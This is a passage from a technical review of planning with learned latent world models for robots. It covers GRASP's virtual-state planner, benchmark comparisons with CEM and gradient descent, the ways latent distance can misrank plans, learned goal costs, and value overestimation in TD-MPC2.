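GRASP, the planner that Psenka and colleagues propose, is an attempt to fix both problems without retraining the world model. In an ordinary rollout, the actions determine every intermediate state. GRASP treats these states as additional numbers that the optimizer can choose, which Psenka and colleagues call virtual states. Only the two ends stay fixed: $z_1$ is the encoded current image, and $z_{H+1}$ is the encoded goal $z_g$. A penalty measures how far the sequence departs from what the model predicts:

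$$L_{\text{dyn}}(z, a) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

If the penalty is zero, each state follows from the one before it, so a rollout of the actions ends exactly at the goal. But the penalty is soft during the search, so the sequence may contain jumps that are impossible under the model. Control engineers have long used this approach, known as collocation or multiple shooting, for systems whose equations they know.

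The approach has two advantages. First, the predictor can process all $H$ steps in parallel, because no step depends on the result of the previous one. Second, each term involves only two neighbouring states and one action, so the gradient contains no long product of Jacobians. For linear models, Psenka and colleagues prove that the largest curvature is at most $6(1 + \lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2)$ for any plan length. In the example with factors of 1.2, this limit is about 21, while the curvature for the ordinary rollout is at least 166 million. The lower curvature permits much larger gradient steps, but the search may still be slow if the cost is nearly flat in some directions.

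The optimization can still get stuck in local minima. For example, the virtual states can settle on a straight line through a wall, with one impossible jump that no small change can shorten. GRASP therefore adds Gaussian noise to the virtual states after every update, but not to the actions. Psenka and colleagues reason that a planning problem often depends on finding one or a few intermediate states, such as the doorway in Wall, and that random changes to the states find them faster than random changes to the actions.

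### Why state gradients are easy to exploit

Free states let the optimizer reduce the penalty by changing $z_t$ so that the predictor's output moves closer to $z_{t+1}$. This creates a new weakness, because the altered $z_t$ may not be a real situation from which the action leads to the next state. Psenka and colleagues found that adding a tiny change to almost any state can produce almost any output. They took three states far from the goal, kept the action at zero, and moved each state slightly along the gradient. From each altered state, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal in a single step.

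Image classifiers have the same flaw. A change too small for people to notice can produce a completely different label. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data in their *GRASP* conference poster. Encoded images occupy only a thin part of the latent space, and training does not constrain the predictor's output for vectors just outside it. Actions have far fewer dimensions, and the training data cover them much more densely. In the DINO-WM setup that Terver and colleagues used for PushT, the predictor receives 10 numbers for the actions and about 98,000 for the image (256 patches with 384 features each).

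An obvious remedy would be a loss whose gradients do not depend on how the predictor responds to changes in the state. Psenka and colleagues prove that such a loss cannot do its job. No differentiable loss over states and actions can have both of these properties for every smooth world model:

1. Its minimizers are exactly the feasible trajectories, meaning those in which every state follows from the previous one according to the model.
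2. Its gradient with respect to the states does not depend on the predictor's state Jacobian.

The proof needs only two steps, with one free state $z_2$ between the start and the goal. The loss can depend on $z_2$, on the two actions, and on the two predictions $y_1 = \mathrm{pred}(z_1, a_1)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{pred}(z_2, a_2)$. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to $z_2$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_2} + \left(\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{pred}}{\partial z}(z_2, a_2)\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_2},$$

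where $\partial L/\partial z_2$ counts only the direct dependence on $z_2$. Two models can make the same prediction at $(z_2, a_2)$ and still have completely different Jacobians there. The second property requires the gradient to be the same for both, which is possible in general only if $\partial L / \partial y_2$ is zero everywhere. The loss then ignores the second prediction altogether.

Suppose two models agree about the first step but not the second. In one, the goal is reachable from state P but not state Q, and in the other, it is reachable from Q but not P. The loss has the same minimizers for both models even though their feasible trajectories differ, which contradicts the first property.

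### How the full planner works

GRASP gives up the first property. It blocks gradients through the state that the predictor receives, a technique known as stopping the gradient, but keeps the gradients for the actions. With a bar over states that the optimizer treats as constants, the complete loss is

$$L(z, a) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert \mathrm{pred}(\bar z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert \mathrm{pred}(\bar z_t, a_t) - z_g \rVert^2.$$

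With the gradient stopped, each virtual state moves only towards the prediction made from the state before it. Nothing pulls it towards a position from which the next action would lead to the next virtual state, so the sequence drifts towards a rollout of the current actions, whether or not that rollout reaches the goal. The second sum, a dense goal term weighted by $\gamma$, is needed to counteract this drift by pulling every one-step prediction towards the goal.

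The search proceeds as follows:

1. Place the virtual states on a straight line between the encoded start and goal, add some noise, and set all actions to zero.
2. Run the predictor on all steps in parallel and compute the loss.
3. Move each action down its gradient, and move each virtual state towards the prediction from the previous one.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the virtual states, then return to step 2.
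5. At regular intervals, roll out the actions from the real starting state, reset the virtual states to this rollout, and take some ordinary gradient steps on the final cost.
6. At the end, return the actions and discard the virtual states.

The noise does not build up along the plan as it would in a noisy rollout. Psenka and colleagues show that, if the prediction stays fixed, the virtual state fluctuates around it with variance $\sigma^2 / (4\eta_z(1-\eta_z))$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\eta_z$ is the step size for the states. With their noise level of 0.5 and a step size of, for example, 0.1, each feature would have a standard deviation of about 0.83. The planner adjusts the action before a displaced state to reach it and starts the next action from it, so the search can try detours.

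By contrast, the dense goal term discourages detours because it rewards getting closer to the goal at every step. Psenka and colleagues note that with a linear model and no noise, GRASP settles on the greedy path. Any detours it finds must therefore come from the noise, the model's non-linearity, or the periodic rollouts.

Tests on PushT with 40 actions show how much each part contributes. The standard version takes 25 ordinary gradient steps after every 100 noisy ones.

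| Version of GRASP | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.0% |
| No ordinary gradient steps | 1.6% |
| No noise on the states | 54.8% |
| Twice as much noise | 50.6% |
| State gradients not stopped | 46.6% |

GRASP needs its ordinary gradient steps, even though they use the long product of Jacobians that it otherwise avoids. The noisy phase seems mainly to give gradient descent better starting points. The noise itself adds only about four percentage points, and simpler methods come close to GRASP's results. Plain gradient descent with noise reached up to 55.8% (±4.4 points) on the same task, although it was much slower.

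### Results by horizon

Psenka and colleagues compared GRASP with CEM, gradient descent and LatCo, an earlier method that also optimizes states and actions together but does not stop the state gradients. They tuned each planner separately for every horizon, used world models trained the same way as DINO-WM, and ran 500 trials per setting. The table gives the success rate on PushT and the median planning time of the successful trials.

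| Actions in the plan | CEM | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4%, 35.3 s | 51.0%, 18.0 s | 15.0%, 598.0 s | 59.0%, 8.5 s |
| 50 | 30.2%, 96.2 s | 37.6%, 76.3 s | 4.2%, 1,114.7 s | 43.4%, 15.2 s |
| 60 | 7.2%, 83.1 s | 16.4%, 146.5 s | 2.0%, 231.5 s | 26.2%, 49.1 s |
| 70 | 7.8%, 156.1 s | 12.0%, 103.1 s | 0.0% | 16.0%, 79.9 s |
| 80 | 2.8%, 132.2 s | 6.4%, 161.3 s | 0.0% | 10.4%, 58.9 s |

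At 40 actions, CEM's success rate is 2.4 percentage points higher than GRASP's, but this difference is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points. GRASP is four times as fast. From 50 actions on, GRASP has the highest success rate, with the clearest lead at 60, but it solves only about one in ten tasks at 80. The times for the longest plans are hard to compare because each median covers only the tasks that the planner solved, which at 80 actions means 14 tasks for CEM and 52 for GRASP.

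Plain gradient descent also overtakes CEM at 50 actions, or 100 numbers, since each action has two. This is close to the rough estimate for CEM with 30 elites, in which random movement exceeds progress beyond roughly 90 numbers. The match may be a coincidence, since the tasks with longer plans were also harder and every planner did worse on them.

GRASP has little advantage over CEM on short plans. On PushT with 20 actions, CEM solved 96.0% of tasks, GRASP 89.2% and gradient descent 88.4%. On Wall, CEM did better than GRASP at every horizon tested, from 10 to 30 actions.

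In their poster, Psenka and colleagues add results with other world models. On Reacher with LeWM, GRASP reached 70%, compared with 42% for gradient descent and 38% for CEM. On Cube, it beat CEM by 4 to 8 points. They modified the method for most of these tasks, for example by varying the noise during the search or, on PushT, by using CEM for the periodic refinement, so it is unclear how well one fixed version of GRASP would do across tasks.

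### Success in the model and in the simulator

Gradient descent does far better in Psenka and colleagues' experiments than in Terver and colleagues'. On PointMaze and Wall, Psenka and colleagues report success rates of 92% to 95% for plans of 10 to 30 actions, while Terver and colleagues report less than 22% for plans of 30 actions. Tuning and the choice of start and goal positions may each explain part of the gap.

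The two groups also measured success differently. Terver and colleagues executed the plans in the simulator. Psenka and colleagues write that all their metrics measure success "under the learned world model". Taken literally, this means a trial succeeds if the model predicts that the plan reaches the goal. Their results would then measure how well each planner minimizes $\hat C$, and an adversarial plan would count as a success.

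In the PointMaze test described above, gradient descent lowered the predicted cost but not the true cost, whereas CEM lowered both. Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, gradient descent does not keep the actions close to the training data, so it can reach latent states that the model never encountered, where prediction errors are large and accumulate. Second, the model is trained to predict the next state accurately, not to have smooth gradients with respect to the actions, so the search may settle in a minimum that exists only in the model. They therefore train the predictor on slightly perturbed states and actions, which smooths the cost surface.

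The finding by Agrawal and colleagues also shows a limit of GRASP's stopped gradients. The planner they tested changes only the actions, yet it still found plans that worked only in the model. Psenka and colleagues argue that action gradients are trustworthy because the training data cover the actions densely, but that holds at best for single steps. Over a full rollout, the gradient for an early action contains the predictor's state Jacobians as factors, and GRASP's periodic gradient steps use this gradient.

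## Does the learned cost measure progress towards the intended goal?

A planner can fail because its cost is misspecified, even with a perfect world model and a perfect search. To separate this fault from model error, researchers either compute the cost on real images instead of predicted ones, or execute many plans and check whether the latent cost ranks them in the same order as a physical measure of progress.

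### Why latent distance is a by-product

Neither term of LeWM's training loss compares a state with a distant goal, although the planner makes that comparison for every candidate plan. The prediction error involves only states one step apart, and the regularizer depends only on the overall distribution of latent states.

A two-dimensional example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose the latent states have a standard Gaussian distribution and the prediction error is zero. Then rotate every latent state about the origin by an angle of $\pi$ times its distance from the origin. The distribution does not change, because each circle around the origin only turns in place. The prediction error can also stay zero, because a flexible predictor can undo the rotation, predict as before and rotate the result.

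However, the distances change. If the goal is at $(2, 0)$, the state $(1, 0)$ was originally at distance 1 and the state $(-1, 0)$ at distance 3. The rotation leaves the goal in place and swaps the two states, so the planner's ranking of them is reversed even though the training loss is the same.

The spiral comes from *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), which uses it to show that a Gaussian distribution alone does not determine the underlying variables. A real encoder is unlikely to learn anything so contorted, because networks tend towards smoother functions. The distances then stay sensible because of this tendency rather than because of the loss.

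DINO-WM has a different version of the problem, because distances in its pretrained encoder reflect visual similarity. The encoder's training did not take into account how far a robot has to travel between two scenes.

### The wrong room can be the cheapest place to stop

Suppose a robot with an on-board camera is in a flat with two identically furnished rooms, each 4 m by 4 m. The left room spans $x = 0$ to 4 and the right room spans $x = 4$ to 8. The only door is at $(4, 4)$. The goal photo was taken in the right room at $(5, 2)$.

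Suppose the encoder represents the robot's distance from the left edge of its room, its distance from the bottom edge, and the brightness of the walls. Brightness is 0 in the left room, 0.1 in the doorway and 0.2 in the right room. The goal is at $(1, 2)$ in the right room, so its latent state is $(1, 2, 0.2)$. The robot starts at $(3, 1)$ in the left room, so its latent state is $(3, 1, 0)$.

| Where the plan ends | Distance left to travel | Cost, lamp off | Cost, lamp on |
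|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.4 m | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| Matching spot in the left room | 5.8 m | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Doorway | 2.2 m | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Right room, 0.5 m from the goal | 0.5 m | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Goal | 0 m | 0 | 0.25 |

With the lamp off, as in the photo, the goal has the lowest cost, but the matching spot in the left room has a lower cost than any place in the right room more than 0.2 m from the goal. If the horizon is too short for the robot to get within 0.2 m of the goal, the lowest-cost plan is to stay in the left room and drive to the matching spot. This reduces the cost from 5.04 to 0.04, although the robot ends up slightly farther from the goal.

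Suppose somebody has switched on a lamp in the right room since the photo was taken, raising the brightness there to 0.7. The goal then has a cost of 0.25, and the position with the lowest cost in the flat is in the wrong room. A longer horizon, a better search or a more accurate predictor would only make the robot reach that position more reliably.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, measured this kind of error in DotWall, a simulated pair of rooms much like Wall. They rendered an image for each possible position of the agent and compared its encoding with that of the goal image. They used no predictor, so the errors could only come from the cost. For pairs of positions in the room without the goal, the position with the shorter route to the goal had the lower cost in 48.5% of cases, which is about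 chance. Their encoder was I-JEPA, a pretrained image network, but cost maps made with DINOv2 also did not always rank positions by route length.

Planning failed where one would expect from the maps. With the raw latent cost, the planner solved 21 of 25 tasks with the start and goal in the same room, but only 6 of 25 with them in different rooms. It did worst when the wall blocked the straight line to the goal, solving 4 of 23 tasks. Some of these failures may have had other causes, such as the detour through the door being longer than the planning horizon.

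### Small objects count for little

Latent distance adds up differences over the whole image, so large objects tend to dominate small ones. Suppose the encoder divides the image into 256 patches, as in DINO-WM, a robot arm covers 20, and a cube covers two. For simplicity, let each patch that looks different from the same patch in the goal image add 1 to the cost.

One plan puts the cube in the right place but leaves the arm somewhere else. Up to 40 patches differ from the goal image, because the arm covers 20 patches that it shouldn't and leaves uncovered 20 that it should cover. Another plan matches the arm's pose in the goal image but never touches the cube. Only four patches differ, so this plan has a much lower cost even though it fails the task. A change in lighting that adds the same amount to every plan's cost does no harm, because the plans keep the same ranking.

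An encoder trained from scratch may barely represent a small object. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) tested this in 30 simulated scenes by ranking 64 random action sequences per scene, once by latent cost and once by the real outcome in the simulator. For plain LeWM, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated, −1 if opposite) was −0.02, so choosing plans by latent cost was about as good as choosing them at random.

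Adding an inverse dynamics task to the encoder's training fixed most of this, raising the correlation to 0.88. In this task, a network predicts the agent's action from two successive latent states, so the encoder must represent whatever the action moved. Adding the task only to the predictor's training gave a correlation of 0.03, and training with shuffled actions gave 0.00, so the fault was in the representation.

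### How well does latent cost rank plans?

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, made the most detailed measurements of this kind for LeWM. For each start-goal pair, they took 64 random plans, scored them with the model, executed them in the simulator and compared the two rankings. The average Spearman correlation was 0.55 on TwoRoom, 0.50 on Reacher and 0.28 on PushT. On PushT, the correlation was positive for 24 of 30 pairs.

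CEM soon stops sampling random plans, so Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement during the search. They also tested DA-LeWM, their variant of LeWM with two extra training tasks: inverse dynamics, and predicting the recorded action from the current state and the goal. After training, they discard the two networks used for these tasks, so the planner is unchanged.

| Plans compared | PushT, LeWM | PushT, DA-LeWM | Reacher, LeWM | Reacher, DA-LeWM |
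|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iteration of CEM | 0.403 | 0.536 | 0.468 | 0.492 |
| Halfway through | 0.227 | 0.253 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Elites of the last iteration | 0.036 | −0.011 | 0.220 | 0.231 |

By the end of the search on PushT, the latent cost contains almost no information about which of the remaining plans is best. Some decline is unavoidable, because the surviving plans have similar outcomes and small errors are enough to reorder them. Wang and colleagues make this precise with two assumptions. First, the predicted final state is never more than $\epsilon$ away from the encoding of the real one. Second, the encoder stretches every physical distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$. If $c(a)$ is the real distance to the goal after plan $a$, the latent distance then satisfies

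$$\mu\, c(a) - \epsilon \;\le\; \lVert \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \rVert \;\le\; L\, c(a) + \epsilon.$$

The model is certain to rank plan $a$ ahead of a worse plan $b$ only if the lower limit for $b$ is above the upper limit for $a$, which means

$$\mu\, c(b) > L\, c(a) + 2\epsilon.$$

Even with a perfect predictor ($\epsilon = 0$), if the encoder stretches some directions twice as much as others, the learned cost is guaranteed to rank plans $a$ and $b$ correctly only when $b$ ends more than twice as far from the goal as $a$. Random plans often differ that much, but the elite plans in the last iteration rarely do.

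Not all the elites were good on PushT, since this version of LeWM, trained for only one pass through the data, succeeded in 49.3% of trials. Their similar outcomes were therefore a problem. Near the goal, the cost can be too uninformative for the planner to reach it, though this depends on the task. In DotWall and PointMaze, Mylonas and Spyropoulos found the raw cost most useful close to the goal and misleading farther away.

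The worst case is a cost that is nearly the same everywhere. When Wang and colleagues removed LeWM's regularizer, the representation collapsed. The highest cost among random plans is normally 3 to 30 times the lowest, but after the collapse it was only about 0.5% higher than the lowest, and success on PushT fell to 2%.

The correlations are rough. Wang and colleagues measured the correlation for LeWM's random plans on PushT three times, with different numbers of start and goal pairs, and got 0.28, 0.34 and 0.40. Their measure of the real outcome is also questionable. It is the plain distance between two sets of seven simulator readings, which cover the positions of the agent and block, the block's angle and the agent's velocity. Positions are in pixels and the angle is in radians. A trial succeeds if the combined position error is below 20 pixels and the angle error is below 20 degrees, or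 0.35 radians. An angle error large enough to fail the task therefore adds almost nothing to the "real" cost, so this cost is not a reliable measure of progress on PushT either.

#### Separating cost error from model error

Wang and colleagues scored predicted states, so a poor ranking could come from the predictor as well as the cost. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) separates these two sources of error for a model called Fork-JEPA. For each task, the experimenters executed 64 random plans from each of 200 starting points. They then compared the model's ranking of the plans with the ranking by true latent cost, computed from the real final image, and the ranking by physical distance to the goal.

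On one task, after a single block of actions, the predicted cost had an agreement of 0.94 with the true latent cost but only 0.50 with physical distance. The corresponding figures were 0.82 and 0.24 on a second task, and 0.63 and 0.08 on a third. On at least the first two tasks, the predictor ranked the encoded outcomes largely correctly, and most of the disagreement with physical distance arose because encoded distance was a poor measure of which outcome was physically closer.

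This also limits a common test of world models, in which researchers check whether predicted and true latent costs rank plans alike. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that each model supplies its own encoder for that test, so a high score means that the model is consistent with itself. Researchers need a separate test to determine whether the robot completes the task.

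#### Knowing where things are is not enough

Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of read-out networks hardly distinguishes good planners from bad ones. On PushT, linear read-outs explained 89% to 90% of the variance in the physical state for LeWM and three variants with extra training tasks, but the models' success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. This fits the suspicion raised earlier about LeWM on TwoRoom, where its read-outs were as accurate as PLDM's but its plans were worse.

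Rank agreement doesn't fully explain success either. Adding only inverse dynamics gave a correlation of 0.42 on random plans and success in 64.0% of trials, while DA-LeWM had a correlation of 0.41 and succeeded in 92.7%. Something that neither measure captures must account for most of that difference, though part of it may be luck because each variant was trained only once. After ten passes through the data, DA-LeWM reached 98.7% on PushT, just 2.7 points above the published figure for LeWM.

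### When planning in latent space equals planning in the world

Klindt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, latent distances are exactly right. Let $s$ be a vector of the world's true variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and let $h(s)$ be the latent state that the encoder computes from an image of $s$. Suppose the encoder only rotates or reflects the true variables:

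$$h(s) = Qs, \qquad Q^\top Q = I.$$

Planning in the latent space then gives the same best plan, with the same cost, as planning in the true variables. For the distance to a goal, the reason is short:

$$\lVert Qs - Qs_g \rVert^2 = (s - s_g)^\top Q^\top Q\, (s - s_g) = \lVert s - s_g \rVert^2.$$

The theorem covers any cost that stays the same when the state is rotated. Distance to a fixed point can change when only the state is rotated, but the result still holds for distance to the goal because the encoder rotates the goal together with the state. The theorem also requires the planner to use the true dynamics, expressed in the latent variables.

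A second theorem gives conditions under which training produces such an encoder. It applies to LeJEPA, a training method that keeps the latent states Gaussian, as LeWM does, and pulls the latent states of successive images together. The true variables must be independent of each other and have a standard Gaussian distribution, and each must change over time according to

$$s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\eta,$$

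where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The best possible encoder is then a rotation or reflection of the true variables. The spiral fails this test because it puts successive states farther apart on average. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. In a somewhat wider class of worlds, where each variable still evolves independently with additive noise, only Gaussian variables give this guarantee. If training gets close to the optimum without reaching it, the error stays small.

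The Wall task violates these conditions. The agent can move right past the dividing wall only when it is level with the door, so its horizontal and vertical positions don't evolve independently. Positions in a bounded room aren't Gaussian either.

Even recovering the true variables up to an exact rotation wouldn't solve the task, because the theorem guarantees only that latent planning is as good as planning with the same cost in the true variables. In Wall, the true variables are the agent's coordinates, and the straight-line distance from the agent to the goal ignores the wall. The conditions also give every variable the same variance, so an irrelevant one, such as the brightness of a lamp, counts as much as the position of an object. A designer can't just delete the latent dimension for the lamp, because a rotation can spread its brightness over all the dimensions. *DSReg* (2026) notes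 that the result still allows each recovered variable to be a mixture of several true ones.

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on Reacher, which has two joint angles. When they sampled the angles from the Gaussian process above, linear maps between the true angles and the latent states reached an $R^2$ of up to 0.95 in both directions. With recorded trajectories from the LeWM project, the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the latent states. They also drew straight lines between encoded start and goal images and looked up the recorded images nearest to each line. For 30 pairs, the encoder trained on Gaussian samples gave paths about as short as those found using the true angles, while the encoder trained on recorded trajectories gave longer ones. This test used no predictor and no search over actions. They suggest collecting training data with something close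 to a random walk, because purposeful behaviour covers the possible states unevenly.

LeWM also differs from LeJEPA in having a learned predictor, and a flexible predictor can compensate for a distorted representation, as in the spiral example. Klindt and colleagues found no such distortion when they added a small predictor in an experiment with eight variables, but their proof doesn't rule it out.

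### Learning the distance from experience

If training leaves the distances partly to chance, an obvious remedy is to train them to measure progress towards the goal. Four recent methods do this, using different sources of information about progress.

#### Counting steps in recordings

*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains a small network to output a cost based on the order of images in recorded trajectories. If one image comes 12 steps after another, the network is trained to output a cost of 12 for going from the earlier image to the later one. For goals taken from other trajectories, training pushes the cost above a minimum value. Unlike ordinary distance, the cost can depend on direction, so it may be lower from A to B than from B to A.

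On recordings of PushT that the model had not seen, the number of steps between two images had a correlation of 0.65 with LeWM's latent distance and 0.95 with the learned cost. Averaged over three trained models, the correlation was 0.91 for the learned cost and 0.79 for ordinary distance in the same models. A high correlation is expected because the network was trained to count these steps. The step count is also an imperfect measure of progress, because the recorded agent may have taken a detour.

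The more accurate ranking led to worse plans on PushT. With the same trained model, the planner succeeded in 69.0% of trials with the learned cost and 86.0% with ordinary distance. Nearly all the failures came after the agent had reached the block. In 50 trials, the planner failed after contact about 14 times with the learned cost and about six times with ordinary distance. Bai and Xiong explain that the last phase requires precise control of the block's position and angle, for which the geometry of the latent space is more useful than a count of steps. Switching from the learned cost to ordinary distance only near the block raised the success rate to 77.6%, still below that of ordinary distance throughout.

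They therefore use the learned cost for TwoRoom and Reacher and ordinary distance for PushT and Cube. On Cube, training with step counts raised success from 68.0% to 82.2%, even though the planner did not use the learned cost. On Reacher, the learned cost has an advantage only when the planner also scores intermediate states. When it scored only the final state, success was 74%, compared with 86% for LeWM.

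#### Shaping distance into a value

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder so that distance itself becomes a measure of the steps remaining. They borrow the idea of a value function from reinforcement learning. An agent pays 1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and the value $V(o, o_g)$ is minus the total it will pay if it acts optimally, with later payments discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. They set

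$$V(o, o_g) = -\lVert \mathrm{enc}(o) - \mathrm{enc}(o_g) \rVert$$

and train the encoder to make each value consistent with the next one in the recording:

$$V(o_t, o_g) \approx -1 + \gamma V(o_{t+1}, o_g).$$

Their loss penalizes underestimating a value more than overestimating it, so good continuations in the data count for more than bad ones. In principle, this lets the method combine trajectories. If one trajectory leads from A to B and another from B to C, the value at A can reflect the whole route to C, even though no single trajectory contains it. Counting steps within single trajectories cannot do this directly.

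The best version of the value method replaces ordinary distance with a quasi-distance, which can be different from A to B than from B to A. It succeeded in 71% and 96% of trials on two versions of the Wall task with different step sizes, and in 63% on mazes, compared with 55%, 89% and 54% for the best standard JEPA. The maze result is based on only 80 trials, so the nine-point gap could be due to chance. With ordinary distance, the value method succeeded in 49% of maze trials, which is worse than the standard JEPA.

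Discounting makes this cost nearly flat far from the goal. With $\gamma = 0.95$, for example, the last step before the goal changes the value by 1, but a step 100 steps away changes it by only $0.95^{99} \approx 0.006$. Small errors in the network can hide such a difference. Destrade and colleagues suspect this is one reason for the remaining failures and suggest separate representations for short and long distances.

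#### Scoring the whole trajectory

*Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps the distance to the goal at the end of the plan as a cost and adds a learned cost for the path to that point. A small network scores each step using the latent state, its change, the remaining difference to the goal and the position within the plan, and the planner averages these scores. Huang and colleagues train the network to give expert trajectories a lower cost than three kinds of bad examples: expert trajectories paired with the wrong goal, expert trajectories with noise added to their intermediate states, and the planner's own failed attempts.

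The combined cost raised success over LeWM by 3 percentage points on PushT, 14 on Cube, 7 on Reacher and 7 on TwoRoom. Part of the average gain came from training with these comparisons, which also changes the encoder. With endpoint distance alone, the retrained model averaged 89.0% success, compared with 85.8% for LeWM. Adding the path cost raised this to 93.5%, while the path cost alone averaged 80.3%.

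Huang and colleagues tested whether the path cost adds anything to endpoint distance by comparing successful and failed trajectories with nearly the same endpoint cost. The successful trajectory had the lower path cost in 83% to 94% of cases, depending on the task. In a second test, the path cost was almost always higher for trajectories with noise in the middle, but this is close to what they had trained it to do. On a real Franka arm, success rose from 10 to 14 of 20 short movements, but 20 movements are too few to be conclusive.

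Planning can also fail when the cost is good but the planner measures the distance at the wrong time. If it plans ten steps but executes only five before replanning, the robot never carries out the second half of that plan. Vesessook and Yang found in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that measuring the distance at the end of the executed part fixed planning on PushT and TwoRoom.

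#### Starting near the goal and working outwards

Mylonas and Spyropoulos leave both the encoder and the predictor unchanged. They train only a small adapter, a network that transforms latent states before the planner compares them with the goal. Their method relies on the raw cost being useful close to the goal:

1. Start the agent at many positions near a goal and let it plan with the current cost.
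2. Record which attempts succeed. Along a successful route, later images should be closer to the goal than earlier ones.
3. Train the adapter to give the later images a lower cost. For failed attempts, rank images by their similarity to successful routes.
4. Repeat, then add starting positions farther away and continue with the improved cost.

Success rose from 54% to 98% on 50 new tasks in DotWall, and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze. When the start and goal were in different rooms, the planner solved 24 of 25 tasks, up from 6. The encoder, predictor and search settings were the same, so the improvement can only have come from the cost.

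The adapter also worked to some extent when Mylonas and Spyropoulos moved the wall and the door. In four new layouts, the share of position pairs in the right order rose from 71.9% to 85.8%. For pairs in the room opposite the goal, it rose from 48.5% to 77.1%. They did not test whether the agent could reach its goals in these layouts.

The gains on DotWall took 6,121 practice attempts and a signal showing whether each one had succeeded. A grid of starting positions can cover the room because two coordinates describe a DotWall state completely. Covering all arrangements of several objects in the same way would take far more attempts.

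The table compares planning with and without each learned cost. In every row except those for Destrade and colleagues, both conditions use the same trained world model.

| Learned cost | Extra information needed | Task | Latent distance | With learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step counts (Bai and Xiong) | none | TwoRoom | 99.0% | 100% |
| | | Reacher | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| | | PushT | 86.0% | 69.0% |
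| Value-shaped quasi-distance (Destrade and colleagues) | none | Wall, small steps | 55% | 71% |
| | | Wall, large steps | 89% | 96% |
| | | Maze | 54% | 63% |
| Endpoint plus path (Huang and colleagues) | practice attempts with success signal | PushT | 98% | 99% |
| | | Cube | 80% | 88% |
| | | Reacher | 84% | 93% |
| | | TwoRoom | 94% | 94% |
| Curriculum (Mylonas and Spyropoulos) | practice attempts with success signal, chosen starting positions | DotWall | 54% | 98% |
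| | | PointMaze | 82% | 96% |

Many of these differences are small. *VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) reports that the success rate in a single test of 50 episodes has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The gains on DotWall and on Wall with small steps are too large to be this kind of noise. All the large gains from changing only the planner's cost are on tasks with walls, where straight-line distance is known to be wrong. For pushing a block, nobody in this group found a learned cost that clearly beats latent distance on its own.

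### Planners that maximize a learned reward or value

An older line of work uses a reward signal instead of goal images. The designer supplies the reward during training, and a network learns to predict it from the latent state. PlaNet (Hafner et al., 2019) learned latent dynamics together with a reward predictor and used CEM to search for the action sequence with the highest total predicted reward. Because the cost is trained on the task's reward, it need not treat similar-looking rooms as equivalent. However, a new task requires a new reward and usually more training, whereas an image-goal planner needs only a new image.

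PlaNet counted rewards only up to its horizon. TD-MPC, by Nicklas Hansen and colleagues, and its successor TD-MPC2 add an estimate of everything that comes later. They maximize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} R(\hat z_t, a_t) + \gamma^H Q\big(\hat z_{H+1}, \pi(\hat z_{H+1})\big),$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward, $\pi$ is a learned policy, and $Q(z, a)$ estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $z$. TD-MPC2 searches with a form of MPPI over only a few steps and includes some of the policy's own proposals among its samples. With such a short horizon, most of what the planner maximizes can come from $Q$, so an error in $Q$ acts like a misspecified cost.

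One such error arises because two different decision-makers are involved. The planner chooses the actions that the robot executes, and these fill the training data. But the training target for $Q$ assumes that the policy will act from the next step on:

$$Q(z_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q\big(z_{t+1}, \pi(z_{t+1})\big).$$

Suppose the planner always takes action A in some state. A's true value is 10, and $Q$ estimates it accurately because the data contain many examples. Action B's true value is 8, but $Q$ estimates 11. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest $Q$ estimate, so it chooses B. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would then try B, get less reward than expected and correct the estimate. Here the planner looks a few steps ahead, finds that B is worse and keeps taking A. The data never include B, so the estimate of 11 is not corrected, and it raises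 the estimated values of all the states that lead to this one.

Such errors accumulate. If the policy's choice adds an overestimate of $\delta$ at every step, the total error $e$ satisfies $e = \gamma(e + \delta)$, and therefore

$$e = \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values end up too high by $99\,\delta$. The overestimate is larger in states where the policy and the planner disagree more, so the planner can favour plans that end in those states. An equal error in every state would not change the planner's choices.

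In *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), Haotian Lin and colleagues attribute persistent overestimation in TD-MPC2 to this mismatch. They add a term to the policy's training that keeps it close to the actions the planner has taken. In the example, the policy would then choose A, for which $Q$ is accurate. The change needs no extra computation during planning, and they report large improvements over TD-MPC2, especially on simulated humanoids with 61 degrees of freedom.

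The value-shaped embeddings of Destrade and colleagues avoid this mechanism because their training targets use the next state in the recording and don't depend on what a separate policy would do there. The embeddings can still be wrong about pairs of states that the recordings rarely connect, which Destrade and colleagues consider likely for distant goals.

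## Can a longer search produce a worse plan?

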